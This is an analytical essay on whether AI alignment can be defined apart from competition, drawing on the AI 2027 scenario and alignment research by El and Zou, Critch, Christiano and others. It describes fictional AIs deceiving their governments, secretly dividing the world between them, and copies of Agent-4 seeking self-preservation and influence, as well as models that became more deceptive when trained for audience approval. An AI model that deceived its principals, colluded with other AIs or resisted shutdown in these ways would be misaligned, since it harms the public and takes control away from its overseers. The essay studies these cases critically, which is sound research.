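In the story, Safer-3 sets out the options and leaves the decision to the President, which fits the first three rows. This restraint is reassuring in an AI that could run a better influence campaign than the CIA. But if the President mainly wants Americans to be safe, he may have chosen badly by his own standards, and an adviser that cared about those standards would have argued with him. DeepCent-1, which is misaligned, gives Chinese leaders similar arguments at the same time, so the advice alone isn't enough to tell which adviser is on its principal's side.

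It is also unclear whether Safer-3 is aligned with the committee. The President consults the members, but AI 2027 doesn't mention a vote. If they formally ordered a deal, the amended Spec would require Safer-3 to follow them rather than him. They might not have a collective preference, though. Suppose, for illustration, that the committee has three equal factions, which rank the options as follows:

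- The hawks prefer racing to a deal, and a deal to holding back.
- The diplomats prefer a deal to holding back, and holding back to racing.
- The sceptics, who think China would cheat, prefer holding back to racing, and racing to a deal.

On a committee with three factions, two may prefer racing to a deal, two a deal to holding back, and two holding back to racing. Whichever option the committee picks, a majority would prefer another. Korinek and Balwit mention this result, which Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century. An AI that serves such a committee has to follow its voting procedure, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide what the AI does.

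Most American voters want AI development to stop, and in March every presidential candidate promises some combination of beating China and staying safe. Voters probably agree that extinction and defeat would both be terrible, but not on how much of one risk to accept to reduce the other. Korinek and Balwit's standard doesn't settle that question. The strategy is hostile to Chinese citizens because it aims to defeat their country militarily or destroy it from within.

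Safer-3 is arguably socially misaligned with respect to humanity as a whole, since nearly everyone wants to avoid extinction and it is helping with a plan that it considers riskier than a deal. But people who agree that extinction is bad may still disagree about running a 5% risk of it to prevent something else they fear. Their shared view clearly rules out an AI that tries to kill everyone, but is less useful for judging an AI whose owners knowingly accept some risk of extinction.

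The President in *AI 2040* proposes joint regulation to China, though Astral Codex Ten explains that American leaders in that story are wise "by narrative fiat". Safer-3, the AI in *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending, could have served that President as faithfully as it served the leaders in its own story.

### The bargain with DeepCent-2

In July 2028, DeepCent-2 contacts Safer-4 without the knowledge of China's leaders. It admits, in a way it can later deny, that it doesn't care about China at all. It wants to accumulate resources and do interesting research forever, and it regards the Chinese population as an annoyance. Safer-4 replies that its own alignment training succeeded. It says its American masters are "as yet not ambitious enough to realize their destiny", but that it will one day help them fill the universe with colonies of Americans and their allies.

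The two AIs quickly agree on terms. Safer-4's side is stronger, so Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 will let Safer-4 replace the Chinese government with an American puppet state in return for a few per cent more of the resources. Neither trusts the other, so they will jointly design Consensus-1 to enforce the agreement, and its duty to do so will override any later orders or retraining. They also draw up a decoy treaty for the public. It gives both countries almost everything they want and relies on the same enforcement. DeepCent-2 tells its leaders only about the decoy. Safer-4 reports the whole conversation accurately to the White House, and both governments accept the treaty.

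The accurate report is strong evidence that Safer-4 is directly aligned, because it tells its principals the truth while they can still refuse, despite having an excellent opportunity to deceive them, as Agent-4 and DeepCent-2 both do. But it has also bargained for ambitions that its principals don't yet have, so it can't be following their instructions or present intentions. It might be predicting what they would want if they were better informed. However, Safer-4 also advises them and is more persuasive than any human, so if they later want to colonise the universe, it may have either understood what they would want or persuaded them to want it.

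The committee's position is less certain than the White House's. Its members can read the logs of conversations between AIs if the rule on log access covers them. The amended Spec requires approval for changes to a future AI's goals, and Consensus-1 will have a goal that the committee can't later change. AI 2027 says that the American side agrees to the treaty but doesn't say whether the full committee approved it. If only the White House did, Safer-4 may have been loyal to the President but not to the committee, which outranks him.

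The American public gets peace and enormous wealth, but its government misleads people about what it has signed, and Safer-4 helps write the misleading account. OpenBrain's early Spec was supposed to produce honest models. Safer-4 is honest with its principals, but apparently that doesn't stop it from helping them deceive everyone else.

Chinese citizens aren't represented, because the AI that negotiates for their country is trading it away. In 2030, pro-democracy protests break out in China, the government's own AIs sabotage its attempts to suppress them, and a bloodless coup leads to elections. The AIs on both sides have planned this for years. Many Chinese people may be delighted with the result, but the main objection is that two AIs and a foreign government decided how China would be governed without asking anyone who lives there. Korinek and Balwit's definition of an externality can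 leave this objection out. They define it as an effect on people who haven't agreed to it and whom the beneficiary doesn't compensate, and one could count prosperity and elections as adequate compensation. They themselves warn that measures of welfare can miss moral considerations of this sort.

American diplomats had warned China in June, without success, that DeepCent-2 was probably misaligned, and its confession gave them a reason to try again. AI 2027 considers having White House officials swear under an AI lie detector that DeepCent-2 is a traitor, but says that China wouldn't trust an American detector and that DeepCent-2 might sabotage a Chinese one. These objections are fair, but the bargain also gives the Americans a reason not to try very hard, because they profit from the betrayal.

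For everyone else, the bargain is better than the race it replaces, because it prevents a war that could have killed many people. That probably meets the minimal standard that nearly all of humanity agrees on. Yet it also permanently gives part of the universe to a misaligned AI. Another note in AI 2027 lists property rights in space among the questions that need a collective decision, but the two AIs divide the resources before anyone could hold that debate.

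### Goals that depend on the rival

A government's goals may depend on what China does, so they may not be settled in the way this section has assumed so far. The government may want its AI to be cautious if China is cautious and aggressive if China isn't. An AI that was always cautious or always aggressive would then fail to do what the government wanted. A full statement of the government's goals would have to include conditions about China.

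One could reply that only the instructions depend on China, not the goals. A government could have security as its fixed goal and treat caution and aggression as ways of achieving it. In the earlier payoff tables, for example, when the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI is 50%, the United States does best to slow down if China slows down and to race if China races, although the value it places on each outcome never changes. An AI that shared those values could work out for itself when to slow down and when to race.

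This reply explains much of the apparent dependence and suggests a better way to write a Spec. A rule such as "be cautious if China is cautious" could go badly wrong if China kept a secret datacentre. An AI that understood the purpose of the rule would allow for that possibility.

But the tables also assign a value of 10 to beating China and 2 to losing to it, so the fixed goals include the rival. This needn't be a problem if the government cares about victory only because it expects a victorious China to threaten Americans. If China became harmless, the government would stop caring who won. Some leaders, however, want to be ahead for its own sake. They would gain nothing they wanted from a deal that made both countries equally safer and richer, although a government that wanted security would benefit. "We win, they lose" sounds like a goal of superiority, and an AI pursuing it would have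 to keep track of how the other side was doing.

We can't tell which kind of goal the President has. He rejects a deal that would give each side most of what it wants, which suggests he wants superiority. But he also expects he can make a deal later if the race goes badly, so he may just be holding out for better terms. *Position* (2024), a paper summarising Gabriel's options, gives a related reason not to align AI with people's preferences: people have preferences about how *others* behave. An AI that served a desire to see China lose would be directly aligned with the President and working against more than a billion people.

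Another difficulty for the reply about fixed goals is that people also revise their goals under threat. China's General Secretary, for example, had long dreamed of concentrating on manufacturing before he committed his country to the AI race. We can nearly always describe such a change as a new means to some more abstract goal that stayed the same, in his case a strong China. But the more abstract the goal, the less it guides an AI's actions. To pursue "strength" or "security", an AI needs to know how much of everything else to give up for it.

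Those trade-offs provide a rough test of whether a goal has changed. Suppose that, before the crisis, the President would accept at most a 1-percentage-point increase in the chance of losing control of AI in return for a 10-point reduction in the chance of a Chinese victory. This implies that he considers losing control ten times as bad as a Chinese victory. If by February 2028 he would accept up to 5 points for the same reduction, he now considers it only twice as bad. His underlying goals may be the same if he has learned that a Chinese victory would be worse than he thought. But if he has learned nothing new and is simply more frightened, the rivalry has changed what he cares about.

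If the President's goals have changed in this way, the AI must choose between his old priorities and his new ones. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so AI should be aligned with those things and treat preferences only as evidence of them. On this view, an AI could ask whether the President's reasons support his new priorities or whether he is panicking. That seems wiser than obeying every change of mood. But an AI that set aside his orders because it claimed to know his real values would be hard to distinguish from one that had stopped serving him. The committee's ranking of orders avoids this danger by favouring instructions, but the AI will then faithfully carry out whatever goals its principals have adopted because of the rivalry.

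A reasonable compromise would be for the AI to point out the change, remind the President of what he used to say and ask him to confirm the order. The committee's rules include a similar check, since changing the Spec requires the full committee. But the President can choose a race by giving an order, without changing the Spec.

### After the competition ends

In March 2028, the committee asks Safer-3 whether it could rewrite the Spec to balance everyone's interests equally. The members wonder whether "everyone" means all humans, only Americans, or some compromise in which each member's opinion gets equal weight. They mostly avoid answering because they have more pressing matters. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) argues that people have to agree on principles collectively to prevent some from simply imposing their views on the rest. The third option would be a compromise only among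 the committee's ten to twenty members.

The treaty with China settles the most pressing matter in July, but the committee keeps its power. When voters ask in September who controls the AIs, the Vice President describes a group of experts and technocrats. His opponent wants Congress to be in charge, and the Vice President answers that Congress would be too slow for such a fast-moving situation. That argument was stronger in February than in September, when there is less need for speed because the two countries are replacing their chips under the treaty.

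AI 2027 suggests that the committee could still give up its power. Some members may want a more democratic future and could alert Congress or the press, and a divided committee couldn't turn all of its AIs against the public. Rivalry within the committee, which a single ruler with loyal AIs wouldn't face, has already done some good. Before the election, the members give both main parties the same access to Safer-3, partly on principle and partly because somebody might expose them if they didn't.

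Some committee members are ambitious, and others may worry that a more open government would uncover crimes they committed on their way to power. Superintelligent advice could let them keep control without violence and at almost no risk, perhaps with elections that only looked democratic. AI 2027 would count it as subverting democracy if the committee permanently denied people access to honest AIs. By 2029, the AI advisers on people's phones try to answer honestly "except on certain topics", which is at least a step toward denying that access.

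Rodriguez and Cox summarise the two endings of *AI 2027* as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. Their summary is a little stronger than the scenario, which treats both of the Oversight Committee's possible futures as plausible. But a note to the race ending makes a similar comparison, using the term "conditioners" from C. S. Lewis's essay *The Abolition of Man* for people who can "cut out all posterity in what shape they please". The conditioners are Agent-4 and its Chinese counterparts in the race ending, and the Oversight Committee in the slowdown ending.

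## What competition does to AI systems that seem aligned one by one

Competition pushes developers to cut safety to keep up and governments to give AI more aggressive orders. It can also make AI systems go wrong even though they seem aligned when people examine them one at a time. A company may train a model on whatever wins customers, and the model may learn to mislead them, a fault that good enough testing would find. Or several AIs may each serve their own principal faithfully but together bring about something that none of those principals wants, and inspectors could test every one of those AIs without finding a fault.

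### Training a model to win over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win contests for an audience's approval and measured what else changed. The title refers to Moloch, the blogger Scott Alexander's name for whatever keeps a system going when everyone in it hates it.

Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches for electronics from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They were instructed to stay truthful. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

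For each item, the model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who each commented on both versions and chose one. In rejection fine-tuning, El and Zou trained the model to imitate the version most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning behind it, and discarded the other. In text feedback, they also trained the model to predict the audience's comments, which might teach it which parts of a message had worked.

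Each trained model then competed against its untrained self, and GPT-4o checked the messages for problems. These are the results for text feedback.

| Task and model | Contests won after training | Problem | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresenting the product | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
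| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Populist rhetoric also became more common in the campaign statements, as did encouragement of harmful behaviour in the posts. A problem became rarer only in Llama's social media posts. The individual changes were often small. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the figure in the article was at least 78.

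The 6.3% increase in sales and 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing reported together in the study's abstract come from different training methods. Rejection fine-tuning put Llama 6.3 percentage points above an even split in sales and raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. Text feedback put it 5.9 points above and raised misrepresentation by 14.0%. The abstract's election figures mix results from two models. Its social media figures do belong together and are the most striking, since Qwen's disinformation rate nearly tripled.

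Some of the percentages also represent very few messages. Llama's 14.0% rise in misrepresentation is about three more pitches out of 1,024, and Qwen's social media result is about 32 more posts. El and Zou repeated the checks three times and reported how much the results varied. That variation shows how consistently GPT-4o judged the messages, but not how much retraining the models would change the results.

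When El and Zou replaced the audience's biographies with demographic profiles (such as age, sex, education and income), the trained models still won more contests. On average, populism rose by 19.3% and misrepresentation by 18.0%, but election disinformation didn't change and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. The evidence that training for approval changes a model's behaviour is fairly good, but which faults appear depends on the audience whose approval the model is trained to win.

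El and Zou partly addressed the obvious weakness of using a simulated audience by showing real people pairs of sales pitches. People preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, very close to the simulated result. The comparisons confirm that the pitches were more persuasive, but they didn't measure how customers would behave after receiving the watch case and finding that it wasn't silicone.

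### Competition or the reward

The training involved very little competition. The rival pitch was a second attempt by the same model, and it couldn't adapt to its opponent. A company with no competitors could have used the same procedure to sell more watch cases. The audience saw only the messages, so it couldn't notice an invented detail, and the training rewarded whatever the audience liked. That reward, rather than competition, probably caused most of the invented details.

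Two further experiments would help separate the causes. Researchers could keep the contest but give the audience the product description and tell it to reject false claims. If misrepresentation then fell, the reward would be the cause. They could also keep the original audience and have it rate one pitch at a time. If misrepresentation rose just as much, the contest would have added nothing. Comparing El and Zou's two training methods can't separate the causes, because both rely on the same choice between two messages.

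Competition matters more at an earlier stage, when a company decides what to reward. A seller that went back to the untrained Llama while its rival kept the version trained with text feedback would win about 44% of contests instead of half. The seller therefore has a good reason to keep the trained model, even if it dislikes the model's exaggerations. But real competitors have a reason to expose each other's false claims, and real customers can complain. El and Zou acknowledge that people with outside knowledge might penalise fabrications.

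A supplier can also refuse to train for certain rewards, which removes the temptation for all its customers. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the election task. They found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media.

### Selection among Agent-4's copies

AI 2027 describes a similar process inside OpenBrain. Individual copies of Agent-4 don't mind being shut down, because it happens all the time during research. But the whole collective, and medium-sized groups within it, do try to preserve themselves and gain influence. AI 2027 says this is because survival and influence help a group get whatever else it wants, and because groups that don't seek them tend to be outcompeted. It says both reasons apply to human organisations too.

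AI 2027 doesn't explain what the groups compete for. It could plausibly be computing power or success in training, where whole virtual companies of Agent-4 copies work on long tasks. Either way, self-preservation will spread without anyone rewarding it on purpose if groups that protect their projects finish more of them and OpenBrain keeps whatever finishes projects.

This would make interviews with single copies misleading. A copy could truthfully say it didn't object to being switched off while its group was arranging to stay on. Investigators would have to study how groups of copies behave, which is harder. The rivalry also doesn't depend on DeepCent, because groups of Agent-4 copies could still compete with one another inside OpenBrain's datacentres even if China abandoned AI.

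AI 2027 is an imperfect example of competition making good AIs misaligned, because Agent-4 starts out misaligned. Selection among groups only adds to a problem that OpenBrain already has.

### Processes that no single company controls

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch argues that AI could lead to human extinction without any single person or AI being the cause. He gives the analogy of a group of people walking to a restaurant. If somebody distracts one of them, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives. Critch calls such a process "robust" because it survives interference with one participant, and "agent-agnostic" because it doesn't matter much who does what. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, explains that roles such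 as producer and consumer account for the outcome better than the decisions of particular firms do.

Critch's main example is the "Production Web". Companies adopt AI tools that manage staff and recommend profitable decisions, and those without them fall behind. The most automated companies negotiate fastest, so they increasingly trade with one another and eventually form an economy that needs nothing from the companies outside it. People receive cheap goods and generous redundancy pay, which makes it hard to prove in court that anyone was harmed. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely keeping it content. In the end the companies use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

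Critch tells the story several times with different details. Managers lose their jobs before engineers in one version and after them in another. Banks may be too slow for the automated companies, which then abandon ordinary money, or banks may automate to keep up. Countries with strict rules loosen them when production moves elsewhere. The outcome is the same each time because any company that slows down loses business to one that doesn't. Armstrong and colleagues modelled a race to cut safety, which Critch counts as another process of this type.

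Critch concludes that people can try to give every AI a strong preference against pushing humans aside, or they can reduce the competitive pressure and create ways for companies to cooperate. He thinks both are valuable and probably necessary. If he is right, aligning or shutting down one company's AI would achieve little, because another company would take over its role.

A reader who otherwise praises the post points out that its scenarios assume a very efficient economy. Large companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers may object to automation. Both slow the process down, which might give governments time to respond.

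### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, whose definition of intent alignment came up earlier, thought Critch's companies failed for a more familiar reason, which was that their AIs were misaligned with the shareholders. He accepted that companies run by aligned AIs would automate, trade and invest as hard as they could. But he argued that an AI aligned with a company's shareholders would use the company's wealth as they wished, and they would presumably wish to go on having water, so it would not let them die. Critch's own text gives this objection some support, because it describes the companies' true objectives as opaque products of training for productive business practices.

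Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story* after reading Critch's post, and the two are similar in many ways. But Christiano was trying to work out what would happen if alignment turned out to be hard, so he and Critch could agree about much of the story and still disagree about what researchers should work on.

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. In his scenario, a company's board at first meets regularly with its AI chief executive to correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to manage without them. The AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Other boards do the same, and each wishes the others would stop. Critch also noted that even near-perfect alignment leaves little margin for error. If each decision preserves 99.99% of what the owners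 want and the losses compound, about 37% is left after 10,000 decisions and practically nothing after a million. The losses compound only if nobody corrects them, and the boards have given up the meetings where they made corrections.

To Christiano, an AI that keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting away from what they want was a central example of misalignment. That part of the dispute is largely about what "misalignment" means. The rest is about how much it costs to look after human interests, which Christiano thought was very little. Christiano estimated that if most owners reinvested 99% of their income and one reinvested only 95%, spending the rest on people, that owner's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the reinvestment rate, the share falls by only about 31%.

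This is a strong argument about the long run, since a society that kept 69% of its share of a vastly larger economy would have plenty to live on, but it is weaker for a short race. Safer-1 and Agent-4 differ in research speed by a factor of 3.5. If a company's capabilities grew 3.5 times more slowly than its rival's, they would not quite double while the rival's grew tenfold. Keeping people alive and comfortable may require little sacrifice while making sure that an AI wants to do so requires a lot, and companies would have to make most of that second sacrifice in the months when they are least able to.

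### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes a broader argument than Critch's. It argues that people could gradually lose influence over society's main systems, to the point of an existential catastrophe, without hostile AI or any single great advance. Current trends and incentives could be enough. For example, employers pay people because they need workers, and governments listen to people partly because they need tax revenue. If AI does the work and generates the tax revenue, employers and governments have less reason to consider what people want, even if each employer's AI does what the employer asks.

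*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one such path, in which AI displaces people from viable jobs until they can't afford basic necessities. It classifies this kind of loss of control as unintentional, with many agents involved and no single defining event. Much of the remedy would therefore have to come after the AI is built, through how society uses it and provides for people.

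The slow pace is the argument's main point but also a weakness, because people who lose influence gradually have time to notice and object. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Interruptions are possible, since companies paused training in the summer of 2026, but those companies were responding to specific incidents, which a gradual decline might never produce.

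*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides failures among AIs into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In miscoordination, AIs with compatible aims fail to work together. Conflict can arise even when each AI does its job. In one of Critch's stories, two countries build automatic systems that retaliate against any attack, and each system deters the enemy as intended until one malfunctions and starts a war. The paper's example of collusion is the pricing software used by German petrol stations. Two programs that each maximise their own station's profits may learn to keep prices high without anyone telling them to, which benefits the station owners but harms drivers.

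### Two faithful AIs

A numerical example makes Critch's account of the boards clearer. Suppose two companies compete for the same customers. Each earns $50 million a year and spends 20% of its staff's time checking its AI's work. Lighter checks let a company work faster, so for every percentage point by which its checks are lighter than its rival's, it gains $3 million a year and the rival loses the same amount. Each point a company cuts also adds $2 million to its own expected losses from accidents.

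Both owners tell their AIs to keep the company from falling behind. Neither AI can see what the rival is about to do, so every month each one aims for two points below the rival's last known level.

| Month | Time spent on checks at each company | Profit at each company, in millions a year |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 50 |
| 1 | 18% | 46 |
| 2 | 16% | 42 |
| 5 | 10% | 30 |
| 8 | 4% | 18 |

Each AI can honestly defend every cut. A two-point cut costs the company 4 million. It brings in 6 million if the rival stands still and prevents a loss of 6 million if the rival cuts too, so it is worth 2 million either way. But because both companies cut, neither gets ahead, and each company's annual profit falls by 4 million every month. By the eighth month, both have reached a level of checking that either owner would have rejected at the start.

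Neither AI has lied, disobeyed or pursued aims of its own. Giving one company a more faithful AI wouldn't help, because on these numbers cutting best serves that company's own interests.

### When aligned AIs could prevent this

One reply is that an AI that really served its owner would do more than obey. In the first month, it would warn that the two companies were heading for 4% and a profit of 18 million, and suggest that they agree to stay at 20%. The rival's AI would have the same reason to suggest this. If AIs are better than people at negotiating and at detecting cheating, they should also be better at escaping such traps. This reply holds in the example under certain conditions.

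The owners have to want the advice and act on it. An AI that treats "don't fall behind" as its whole job may never mention the larger problem, and a board that has cancelled its meetings may not hear about it. A warning is also not always enough. In AI 2027, the President races despite a warning from Safer-3.

The owners also need to be able to make a lasting agreement. Competition law may make this difficult, since regulators are rightly suspicious when rivals agree to work more slowly. Cheating also has to be detected soon enough. Suppose one company secretly cuts its checks to 4% while the other stays at 20%. It earns 66 million a year until the other finds out and does the same, after which both earn 18 million. Cheating pays only if it stays hidden for more than two thirds of the period the companies care about. Over ten years, that would take nearly seven years of secrecy, so an agreement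 should be easy to keep, but if the race will be over in three months, about two months of secrecy is enough.

Agreement is easier when few parties have to join. A handful of governments control most of the world's wealth and computing power, and truthful AI advisers would warn leaders who were about to lose everything. Leaders have restrained themselves before when the alternative was nuclear war. Critch's story is therefore hard to believe if every government has such an adviser and can still regulate its companies. This argument is less reassuring if small companies can build equally dangerous AIs, or if the advisers are poor at predicting a kind of disaster that has never happened.

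Finally, the people who would suffer need someone to negotiate for them. In the example, each company pays for its own accidents. If the public paid instead, both companies would earn 50 million at 4%, as they did at 20%, and their AIs would have no reason to propose stricter checks. El and Zou make the same point about deceptive advertising and disinformation, which usually harm the public. Better cooperation between the AIs could also make things worse for outsiders, as it does for drivers when petrol stations' software keeps prices high. The bargain between Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 is a more extreme case.

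## Can alignment be defined without reference to competitors?

It is easy to finish AI 2027 believing that alignment makes no sense apart from competition. OpenBrain begins both endings with the same AI, and its fear of a rival seems to decide whether it ends up with a loyal successor or a murderous one. Written out in steps, the reasoning is:

1. At the branch, the two endings share the same AI and the same evidence about it.
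2. Which way the committee votes depends on the rival.
3. The vote decides whether the later AIs are aligned.
4. Therefore, alignment cannot be defined apart from competition.

The premises describe a sequence of events, but the conclusion is about what "aligned" means, so the argument needs something to connect the two.

### Whether the premises are true

AI 2027 gives both endings the same AI and the same evidence. It is harder to show that the committee's vote on whether to slow down depends on the rival. DeepCent is two months behind in both endings, yet the vote differs, and AI 2027 attributes the vote to slow down to public pressure and the committee members' own fears.

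The best support for the premise comes from September, when OpenBrain's leaders are interested in pausing Agent-4 but hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is close. Without DeepCent, OpenBrain would have lost much less by pausing, and circumstantial evidence might well have been enough. The committee would then probably have voted to slow down, though AI 2027 doesn't include an ending without a rival.

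The vote decides whether the later AIs are aligned, but only on the scenario's assumption that quick fixes fail and a slower method works. It can't decide whether Agent-4 is aligned, because Agent-4 is misaligned before the vote. According to AI 2027, training didn't produce perfect honesty because perfect honesty didn't earn the highest scores. A company with no competitors that trained an AI the same way would presumably have got the same result.

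Competition may still explain why OpenBrain trained Agent-4 as it did. In the scenario, OpenBrain fails to align Agent-4 partly because decision-makers were too unwilling to trade away performance for safety. A company that wants to win arms races against China and its American competitors has an obvious motive to protect performance.

If all three premises are true, competition helps determine whether AIs end up aligned or misaligned. But a definition of alignment need not mention what causes it, just as a doctor can define a fracture without mentioning ice, even though many broken legs are caused by icy pavements.

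### Causal and constitutive dependence

A thing depends causally on what brings it about and constitutively on what makes it up. A girl's height depends causally on what she ate as a child. Her being the tallest in her class depends constitutively on her classmates' heights, so if a taller girl joins the class, she stops being the tallest even though she hasn't changed.

This suggests a test for alignment. Keep an AI and its principal (the person or body it is meant to serve) exactly as they are, change only the competitors, and ask whether the AI could go from aligned to misaligned. To reach its conclusion, the argument needs an extra premise along these lines:

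- There could be two AIs exactly alike, with principals exactly alike, of which one is aligned and the other is not, because their competitors differ.

The endings contain no two AIs that have the same aims but get different verdicts on their alignment. Safer-4 and Agent-5 get different verdicts, but they also have different aims. Agent-4 is the same AI in both endings at the moment of the vote, and it is equally misaligned in both. Anyone who accepts the extra premise must have some other reason for it, most likely a particular definition of alignment.

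A definition can mention competitors without making alignment depend on which ones exist. A glass that would break when struck is fragile even if nothing ever strikes it. In AI 2027's sense, an aligned AI obeys the rules of its Spec in all circumstances, including when its developer is two months ahead of a rival. An AI that would start deceiving its overseers if it thought they were losing a race is therefore misaligned, even if nobody ever races them.

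People don't use "aligned" the way they use "genuine", which can depend on a thing's history. A banknote is genuine only if an authorised printer made it, so a perfect copy is still a forgery. If "aligned" worked the same way, competition could be part of an AI's alignment by being part of its history. AI 2027 doesn't use the word that way either. To develop Safer-2, OpenBrain compares the goals and principles in the Spec with the thoughts in the model's written reasoning. That comparison doesn't involve DeepCent, and a model with the same thoughts that was developed under less competitive pressure would also pass.

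### An assistant who is trying to help

Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) defines alignment without mentioning competitors. An AI is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He compares such an AI to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to do what the operator wants. In an AXRP interview (2021), he calls this property "intent alignment", and his stereotypical example of failure is an AI that wants lots of paperclips when humanity wants to flourish.

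The definition concerns the assistant's motives, not its knowledge or ability. An aligned AI can misunderstand an instruction, overlook a harmful side effect, or build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. More knowledge would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned, though Christiano allows that "aligned" may not apply to an AI so limited that it can't recognise H.

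Christiano intends the definition *de dicto*, meaning that the AI must be trying to do whatever H wants. If it buys apples because it thinks H likes them, it is aligned even if H prefers oranges. Read *de re*, the definition would require the AI to be trying to do the particular thing H in fact wants, which is to get oranges.

The distinction helps with goals that depend on a rival. If DeepCent catches up and the White House starts to want speed, an AI that aims to do what the White House wants keeps the same aim and changes its plans. The rival matters only by changing what the White House wants, so the verdict on the AI would be the same if the White House wanted speed for an unrelated reason.

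Christiano calls his definition "extremely imprecise". It is unclear what counts as trying in a machine, and he thinks "what H wants" is even more of a problem. He also warns against inferring an AI's motives from its training objective, since evolution optimised humans for reproduction and most of us don't have that as our aim. These gaps are serious, but they can be filled without referring to competitors.

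### Methods that a developer in a race can afford

A definition of an aligned AI doesn't settle what would count as solving the problem of building one. Many researchers refer to competitors when they define a solution. Christiano himself wants alignment methods to be competitive, meaning efficient enough that developers who use them aren't overtaken by those who don't.

Evan Hubinger separates alignment from competitiveness in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), where he judges each proposal on four criteria. Outer alignment is whether the training goal is a good one, and inner alignment is whether the AI actually ends up pursuing that goal. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead could train the AI this way without losing its lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished AI could do the jobs people want advanced AI for.

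Neither company in the scenario has a method that passes on all four counts when it needs one. DeepCent's quick method is competitive in both senses, but its AI is misaligned. OpenBrain's slower route leads to the aligned Safer-2, but a note in AI 2027 says that OpenBrain "burned their lead" by taking it.

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky says he would accept a powerful AI without perfect human values if it could carry out some decisive task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. The task has to be what he calls a pivotal act, one that stops anybody else from building an AI that destroys the world. A safe AI too weak for this doesn't count as success, because other developers will soon be able to build something stronger. His minimal standard therefore assumes that competitors exist.

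Joe Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2024) sets out a fuller standard, under which the problem is solved if we avoid a bad kind of AI takeover, build the dangerous kind of superintelligent agents, gain the main benefits of superintelligence, and can get a good share of those benefits from such agents. Never building these agents may be wise, but it would avoid the problem rather than solve it. Competitors matter to the first condition because it also covers takeovers by a rival's AI.

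On all of these accounts, we can say whether a particular AI is aligned before asking about its competitors, but whether the developer has done enough depends on those competitors.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

Some people will build misaligned AIs even if competitive alignment methods exist. One argument that these methods would still be enough relies on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources could do something analogous and gain about as much.

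The name "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof about certain symmetrical games. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make a harmless opening move and then adopt that strategy. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have a winning strategy.

Suppose a misaligned AI controls 10% of the world's resources and humans control the other 90%. The humans then amount to nine groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group can copy whatever the AI does, and the total amount of influence is fixed, then by symmetry each group should end up with about as much influence as the AI. By this reasoning, humans together keep about 90% of the influence, so a few misaligned AIs would be a loss but not a catastrophe.

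The groups can copy what the AI does only if they have their own aligned AIs that are about as capable. Making AIs aligned may leave them less capable. As a crude illustration, suppose safety measures made the humans' resources 3.5 times less effective, the same ratio as between Agent-4 and Safer-1, and suppose influence were proportional to resources multiplied by effectiveness. The humans would keep about 72% of the influence. If the safety measures slowed their growth year after year, their share would keep falling.

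The assumption can also fail for reasons other than the extra resources alignment takes. A war could ruin the planet, so the total amount of influence isn't fixed, and an AI that doesn't need a living planet can threaten such a war more freely. An AI that defers to its owner even when the owner is mistaken may lose to an AI with no owner. People with some good aims, such as reflecting or living well, are likely to expand more slowly than something that wants only to expand. People may also hand their resources to an AI they wrongly trust.

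The July 2028 bargain in the slowdown ending illustrates both the assumption and this last failure. The Americans, whose AI is on their side, get a share of space that reflects their strength. China is strong enough to earn a share too, but it has entrusted its strength to DeepCent-2, which keeps the share for itself. To get a share, a country needs an AI that is both aligned and competitive, so it is useful to have separate words for the two properties.

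### Alignment as a property of a whole society

Some definitions of alignment extend beyond a single AI and its principal. Korinek and Balwit's social alignment, for example, counts everyone an AI affects. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) classifies problems by whether one or many humans are delegating to one or many AIs. When many humans delegate to many AIs, it is not obvious whose wishes an AI should follow or which AI to correct when things go wrong.

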